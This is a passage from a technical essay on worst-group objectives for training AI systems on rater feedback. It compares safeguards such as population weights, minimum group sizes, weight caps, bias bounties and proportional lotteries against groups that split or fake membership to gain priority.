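Ranking groups by the corrected lower bound can also deny priority to small groups with large true losses. A group of 50 people with a true loss of 35% would outrank A in fewer than a third of surveys. With 200 raters and the same loss, its lower bound would usually be about 25%, well above A's.

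The choice of bound also affects developers' incentive to collect data. With an upper bound, measuring a small group better tends to improve the reported worst case, but developers can keep a group's score low under a lower bound by never measuring it well.

An auditor can reduce the conflict by using each bound for a different decision. A high upper bound would be a reason to collect more ratings from a group, and a high corrected lower bound would be a reason to give it priority in training. Splitting a constituency would then mostly lead to more ratings being collected from it. A small group in real need would have to wait for its new ratings, and would be protected only if somebody required the developer to collect them.

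## Setting rules for which groups count and how much

Besides improving measurement, the developer can change the objective or the rules for adding groups to the list so that a mistaken estimate does less harm. Each rule reduces the advantage of some kind of splitting, but most also reduce what a small group can get when its need is real.

As before, constituency A is one group of 2,500 raters and constituency B is 50 groups of 50. To show each rule's downside, we add a neglected district with 1% of the population and a true loss of 50%. Everyone else's true loss is 20%.

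### Population weights with a finite exponent

The simplest safeguard is to weight each group by its share of the population and use a power mean of utilities with a moderate exponent, such as p = −1. A group then gains no priority from being copied and very little from noise, as calculated earlier.

A small group's share of the pressure depends on the exponent. The neglected district gets 2.5% at p = −1, about two and a half times its population share, and 64% at p = −10. But at p = −10, a district with a true loss of 35% would get only 9%, and an unlucky fragment with an estimated loss of 33% would get 7%. A low exponent therefore strongly favors severe need but doesn't distinguish moderate need from bad luck.

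This safeguard has a serious gap when p is zero or negative, because a group of fake accounts that all answer "unhelpful" drags the whole score to zero, whatever the group's weight. Adding a constant to every utility, as Ding and colleagues do, helps, but it weakens the priority for the badly served. At p = −1, a constant of 0.1 limits the fake group to about 45% of the pressure, and their constant of 0.5 limits it to about 6%.

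The rules must also specify where the weights come from. *Welfare at Risk* (2025), which measures how a policy affects the worst-off share of a population, lists sample shares, shares of a target population and survey weights as options, and treats estimated weights as only best guesses. Sample shares are a bad choice here, because a developer who collects extra ratings from a small group to measure it better would also raise its weight. Counts of current users avoid that problem, but they give too little weight to any group whose members stopped using the system because it served them badly.

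### Minimum group sizes

A minimum group size limits how finely a constituency can be split. If every group needs at least 500 raters, B can have at most five groups, and the worst of them has an average estimated loss of about 22% instead of 33%.

The developer can work out the minimum from the error that seems tolerable. Let d be the largest acceptable excess of the worst estimate over the truth, σ the spread between individuals, and z the average number of standard errors to the worst of K groups. Then

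minimum raters per group = (σz/d)²

For 50 groups with σ = 0.4 and an excess of 5 percentage points, this comes to 324 raters per group.

Merging groups that fall below the minimum size can hide a neglected group completely. If the neglected district has 50 raters and the developer merges it with 450 people whose loss is 20%, the merged group's loss is 23%. That is only one point above the highest loss that chance alone would typically produce among five groups of 500. As the school rules showed, a uniform minimum also leaves out some communities far more than others.

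The rule does less harm if it sets the minimum as a number of raters rather than a share of the population, because a developer can recruit more raters from a small group but can't increase the group's population share. Someone must then require the developer to collect those raters' ratings by a fixed date. It also helps to decide in advance which groups will merge, preferably groups with similar needs, such as speakers of neighboring dialects. A developer who chooses after seeing the results can hide a badly served district by merging it with a satisfied one.

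### Fixing the list before anyone sees the outcomes

Under this rule, before collecting any ratings, the developer records the groups, the attributes that define them and the procedure for merging them. Anyone can propose a new group later, but it counts only from the next round, with new raters.

This prevents people from sorting raters by their answers or trying 20 attributes and submitting the best one. But B can still gain if its representatives propose a random split in advance, unless the developer divides A in the same way.

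A group with a need that nobody anticipated has to wait one round. That is a minor drawback if rounds are a few weeks apart. But if the developer surveys users once a year, an emergency exception may be worth having, as long as new ratings confirm the problem first.

### Mixing the average with the worst group

The developer can also keep the worst-case term but give it only part of the weight. Ramesh and colleagues, who acknowledge that a pure worst-case objective may be too conservative, propose this variant of their method:

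(1 − χ) × (weighted average loss) + χ × (largest group loss)

With χ = 0.3 and population weights, a group with 1% of the people can receive at most 0.7 × 1% + 30%, or about 31% of the pressure. The neglected district would receive this maximum. As long as it remains the worst off, a 20-point improvement for the district would justify a loss of up to almost 9 points for everyone else.

A fragment that looks worst by chance would get the same 31%, because the rule gives the full bonus to whichever group looks worst, even by a small margin. In the two-constituency file, B's share rises from 50% to about 65%. When B's true loss is 12% and A's is 20%, B still gets about 62%, because one of its groups looks worst in 89% of surveys.

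The weights in the average also matter. Ramesh and colleagues note that the weights can be equal for all groups, but equal weights would give B nearly 99% of the pressure in the first case. They leave the choice of χ for each application to future work.

### Capping each group's weight

Another rule lets weight move toward the worst-looking groups but limits each group to its population share divided by α:

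maximize Σ q_g × (loss of group g), where the weights q_g add up to 1 and q_g ≤ w_g/α

To apply it, the developer sorts the groups from highest to lowest estimated loss and gives each one its maximum weight in that order until the weights add up to 1. The result is the average loss of the worst-off fraction α of people, as far as it can be calculated from the listed groups. In finance this is called conditional value at risk. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe it as the expected loss of the worst subpopulation of size α. At α = 1 it is the plain average. In their examples with several hidden populations, the trained model approaches the minimax solution as α falls to zero.

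If α is 0.2, each of B's groups, with 1% of the population, can have at most 5% of the weight, so the developer has to average at least 20 of them. Their errors partly cancel, and the apparent worst-case loss falls from about 33% to about 25.5%, though the true figure is 20%.

| α | Most a 1% group can get | Apparent worst-case loss | B's average share of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (same as maximin here) | 100% | 33% | almost 100% |
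| 0.05 | 20% | 30% | almost 100% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 25.5% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 22% | 50% |

The last column shows that B still gets nearly all the pressure at α = 0.2, even though the measured loss is much more accurate, because about half of B's 50 groups have estimates above A's and the cap needs only 20 of them. The cap works much better when B is better off. If B's true loss is 12% and A's is 20%, on average only two or three of B's groups look worse than A, and B gets about 13% of the pressure, compared with 89% under maximin.

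Finer splitting can also undo the gain in accuracy. If B consists of 500 groups of five, the cap averages 200 of them, but each group's estimate is so noisy that the apparent worst-case loss rises to about 36%. A cap therefore also needs a minimum group size.

The cap should be based on the number of people rather than the number of groups. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) proposes restricting the weights because an automatic procedure might create a few "outlier" groups that make the worst-case objective useless. One of its versions averages over the worst fraction of the groups, counting each group once. With 51 groups and a fraction of 0.2, about ten fragments would fill the average, and the apparent loss would be about 28%. The weights should instead describe the worst-off share of the population, "not of the cells", as *Welfare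 at Risk* argues.

Authors also define α in opposite ways. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), α = 0.95 means the worst 5%. The paper also notes that with four equal groups at that setting, one group fills the whole tail. The cap then has no effect, and the rule is the same as maximin. The same would happen if A and B were each a single group and α were 0.2.

The cap disadvantages the neglected district. At α = 0.2, the district gets 5% of the weight, so a 20-point improvement there would justify a loss of only about one point for the others in the tail. *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) uses the average loss of the worst α fraction of examples as an upper limit on any group's loss, but this holds only if α is no larger than the smallest group's share of the data. If a group has a smaller share s, its loss is only guaranteed to be at most α/s times that average. With s = 0.01 and α = 0.2, the limit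 is 20 times the average, which is too loose to protect the group.

Applying the cap to individual examples removes the list of groups, so redrawing the groups has no effect. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes this version, in which no example can have more than 1/(αn) of the weight when there are n examples. But this cap works badly with yes/no ratings. With α = 0.2, every system that leaves at least 20% of people dissatisfied gets the same score, because the worst-off 20% have an average loss of 100%.

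A mixture and a cap can be combined. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) derives the limits on each weight. If 30% of the weight goes to the worst-off fifth of people and the rest to the plain average, a group containing 1% of people always has between 0.7% and 2.2% of the pressure.

The next table compares the objectives covered so far. The first two columns of figures include sampling noise, while the last assumes known losses. All averages use population weights.

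| Objective | B's share, everyone at 20% | B's share, B at 12% and A at 20% | Neglected district's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| Power mean, p = −1 | 50.4% | 45.5% | 2.5% |
| Power mean, p = −10 | 59% | 30% | 64% |
| 30% worst group, 70% average | 65% | 62% | 31% |
| Cap, α = 0.2 | 98% | 13% | 5% |
| 30% capped, 70% average | 65% | 39% | 2.2% |
| Maximin | almost 100% | 89% | 100% |

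The power mean with p = −10 does well in all three columns because its response grows with the size of the gap. However, a fake group with zero utility would damage it more than any other rule except maximin, whereas the cap would limit that group to about 5%.

### Scaling a complaint by the size of the group

An auditor can also decide which complaints to act on by multiplying how badly off a group is by how many people it has. Kearns and colleagues do this in their definition of subgroup fairness. A classifier passes if, for every group that the allowed rules can describe,

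(group's share of the population) × (distance between the group's rate and the overall rate) ≤ γ

The rate can be how often people get the favorable decision or how often the classifier wrongly gives a positive result. The distance is measured without regard to direction, so a group that does unusually well can also count as a violation.

Under this rule, people with a shared complaint do better by presenting it together than by splitting into smaller groups. Suppose A's loss is 25% and B's is 20%, so the overall loss is 22.5%. A's score is 0.5 × 0.025, or 0.0125. A fragment of B whose estimated loss is 33% by chance scores about 0.001, about a twelfth of A's score. If A split into 50 equal parts, each part would score only 0.00025.

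Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that the definition allows an auditor to ignore very small groups, and they regard some such allowance as statistically necessary. The allowance can be large. In a survey of 5,000 people, the standard error of A's size-weighted gap is about 0.0028, so γ would have to be about twice that, 0.0057, to avoid frequent false alarms about A. The neglected district has a gap of 30 points but scores 0.003, so it passes. It would need a gap of 57 points to fail.

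Measuring each gap in standard errors is less harsh, because it roughly multiplies the gap by the square root of the group's size. If the neglected district has 50 raters, it would be about five standard errors above the average, a gap large enough for an auditor to notice.

A bias bounty uses a similar product but asks for a solution along with the complaint. In the version by Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, outsiders compete to improve a model in four steps:

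1. A participant submits a rule that identifies a group, along with a new model for that group.
2. The organizer uses held-out data to measure the group's share of the population and how much the new model lowers its loss.
3. If the product of the two is at least 3ε/4, where ε is a tolerance chosen in advance, the organizer accepts the submission.
4. The system then uses the new model for members of the group and the old one for everyone else.

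The participant has to supply a model because some groups are hard for any model, such as pictures of partly covered faces in a face-recognition task. The held-out data stop people from picking examples where the old model happened to fail. If the organizer pays in proportion to the product, 50 separate claims for the same improvement earn no more than one claim for all of B, and some of the small claims may fall below the threshold.

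The fourth step helps one group without taking anything from another, so it avoids the central conflict in worst-case training. Globus-Harris and colleagues add a way to keep later updates from undoing earlier improvements. However, the system has to recognize the group's members from what they enter. A language model can often detect a dialect in a request, but if two constituencies want different answers to an identical question, it would need information about who is asking.

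The bounty also has a drawback for small groups. A 30-point improvement for the neglected district has a product of 0.003, so the organizer would accept it only if ε were 0.004 or lower, and a low ε requires a lot of data. Even with ε = 0.01, the paper's guarantee for 1,000 submissions with a 5% risk of any mistake requires almost 700 million held-out examples. This is a worst-case figure, and a practical program would have to accept a weaker assurance.

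When a group does badly because the developer never collected the right data about it, nobody can submit a better model. Globus-Harris and colleagues list this as the main limitation of their framework, though they note that a loss that stays high despite many attempts is a sign the developer needs new data. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025), an overview of existing programs, mentions the option of paying for valuable information even when no fix is available. That would help small communities that can document a problem but can't train a model. The overview also covers criticism that a company running its own bounty has a conflict of interest and little incentive to use the results.

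### Tying influence to population share

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose limiting directly what a group can gain by lying. They define a group as everyone who has the same favorite answer, and the system responds by choosing among the answers at random with certain probabilities. A method satisfies population-bounded manipulability if, whatever a group with population share w reports,

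probability of the group's favorite answer ≤ γ₁w + γ₂

where γ₁ is positive and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1. A group can then be certain of getting its favorite only if it is the whole population. A companion requirement, population-proportional alignment, sets a minimum: each favorite answer's probability must be at least some fraction of its supporters' share.

The random dictatorship described earlier fully meets both requirements. But developers usually collect comparisons between pairs of answers, which don't show how many people favor each answer most. Kim and colleagues describe two populations that produce exactly the same comparison results. In the first, each of three answers is the favorite of a third of the people, while in the second the shares are two thirds, none and one third.

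The method therefore uses an upper limit on the share of people who like each answer best. Anyone whose favorite is answer i prefers it to every rival, so the share of such people can't exceed i's lowest win rate against any single rival. The method makes each answer's probability proportional to this limit.

The general guarantee is (w + 1)/2, where w is the group's share of the population. This is weak for small groups, at 50.5% for a group with 1% of the population. A more specific bound is often much tighter. If that group's favorite wins only 5% of comparisons with its strongest rival, manipulation can't raise the favorite's probability above 4.8%.

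In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies, a group's average gain from manipulation was 0.061 under standard training on human feedback and below 0.001 under a version of the new method. But the most proportional version made less popular choices, which beat a random movie in 60% of comparisons, against 78% for standard training. For a 3-billion-parameter language model, popularity on more realistic prompts differed by about a point or less.

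Relabeling B's districts has no effect, since people who want the same answer count together whatever their labels. But B can gain by splitting its answer. Suppose A and B are the same size and have one favorite answer each, so each favorite has a probability of one half. If two near-copies replace B's answer, and everyone is equally likely to prefer either copy, all three answers have a limit of 0.5. Each then gets a probability of one third, so B's answers together get two thirds. With five copies, B gets five sixths. A developer who uses this method has to control duplicate answers as carefully as duplicate groups.

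Unlike maximin, the method gives no priority to the worst off. It considers only which answer each person likes best, not how badly the other answers would serve them. If 1% of people can read only a regional language, exact proportionality gives them a readable answer 1% of the time and nothing useful the other 99%, while the majority gets an unreadable answer 1% of the time. A proportional lottery makes more sense for disagreements about opinion or taste, where the losing side can still use the answer.

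### The case for strict maximin with fine groups

Any rule that discounts a group for being small can bring back much of the neglect that worst-case objectives are meant to prevent. This happens if the neglected district gets only 5% of the pressure because it has only 1% of the people. A loss is no easier to bear for someone in a small group, and dividing people into fine groups is often the only way to find it.

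Evidence also suggests that fixed weights can't replace taking each group's losses into account during training. Ramesh and colleagues simulated two groups that differed in both size and preferences, and found that worst-group training did better for the worst-served group than weighting each group by the inverse of its size. They found no significant advantage when the groups were similar in size and difficulty.

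On this view, the developer can keep maximin and deal with noise by measuring better. Suppose the developer collects 200 new ratings from each of the five groups in B that look worst, uses only the new ratings for those five, and then compares them with A. When B's true loss is 12% and A's is 20%, the chance that B wrongly gets priority falls from 89% to about 1%. If one of B's groups has a true loss of 35% and everyone else's is 20%, the chance that this group gets priority rises from just under 60% to about 85%. The 1,000 extra ratings make the survey a fifth larger.

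That is a good answer to the problem of noise, but the strongest objection to strict maximin is that it can require too much even when every loss is known. Suppose one system gives the neglected district, with 1% of the people, a utility of 0.50 and everyone else 0.80, while another gives the district 0.51 and everyone else 0.52. Maximin selects the second, so 99% of people lose 0.28 so that the remaining 1% can gain 0.01. Cousins calls this "minority rule". The finer the groups, the smaller the minority that can impose such a loss, and Globus-Harris and colleagues note that adding groups to a worst-case guarantee worsens the tradeoff when all groups have to share one model.

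The reply is strongest when the worst-off group still gets a usable service, and much weaker when a low score means people can't use the system at all, as when it answers in a language they don't read. A developer could therefore set a minimum standard that every adequately measured group must reach, and use a population-weighted power mean or a capped objective above it. With a standard of 0.45 utility in the example, both systems would pass and the developer could choose the first.

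### Choosing a safeguard

The right choice depends on who controls the list of groups and what they know. If outsiders can propose groups but can't create accounts, the main risks are noise and outsiders searching for group boundaries that favor them. If accounts are easy to create, fake members are a greater danger, and no choice of exponent will prevent them. Any of these rules can also use a shrunken estimate or a corrected lower bound.

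| Split or other change feared | Safeguard to start with | What it leaves open | Cost to a small group in real need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies of a group | Population weights | Noise, if the exponent is very low | It loses the extra weight that equal group weights would give it |
| Random division into many small groups | Minimum number of raters, with a moderate exponent or a cap | Fragments just above the minimum | Merging may hide it until someone collects more ratings |
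| Many boundaries tried after the ratings arrive | List fixed in advance, with new raters for any new group | Random divisions proposed in advance | It waits one round if nobody foresaw its need |
| People sorted by their ratings | Groups defined only by attributes recorded beforehand | Attributes that happen to match the outcome | Its members may share no recorded attribute |
| Invented members | Checks against an independent list of users, plus a cap | Large numbers of convincing fakes | Members without official records may fail the check |
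| False reports within a small group | Cap, plus comparison with outside evidence | Lies that outside evidence can't expose | Outsiders may overlook a need that only members notice |
| One constituency divided more finely than another | The same attributes applied to every constituency | More noise for everyone | Little, if each new group has enough raters |
| A developer merging groups to hide a bad result | Merging rule fixed in advance, with every original group's size and loss published | Groups that were never on the list | None, unless publishing results for a tiny group exposes its members |
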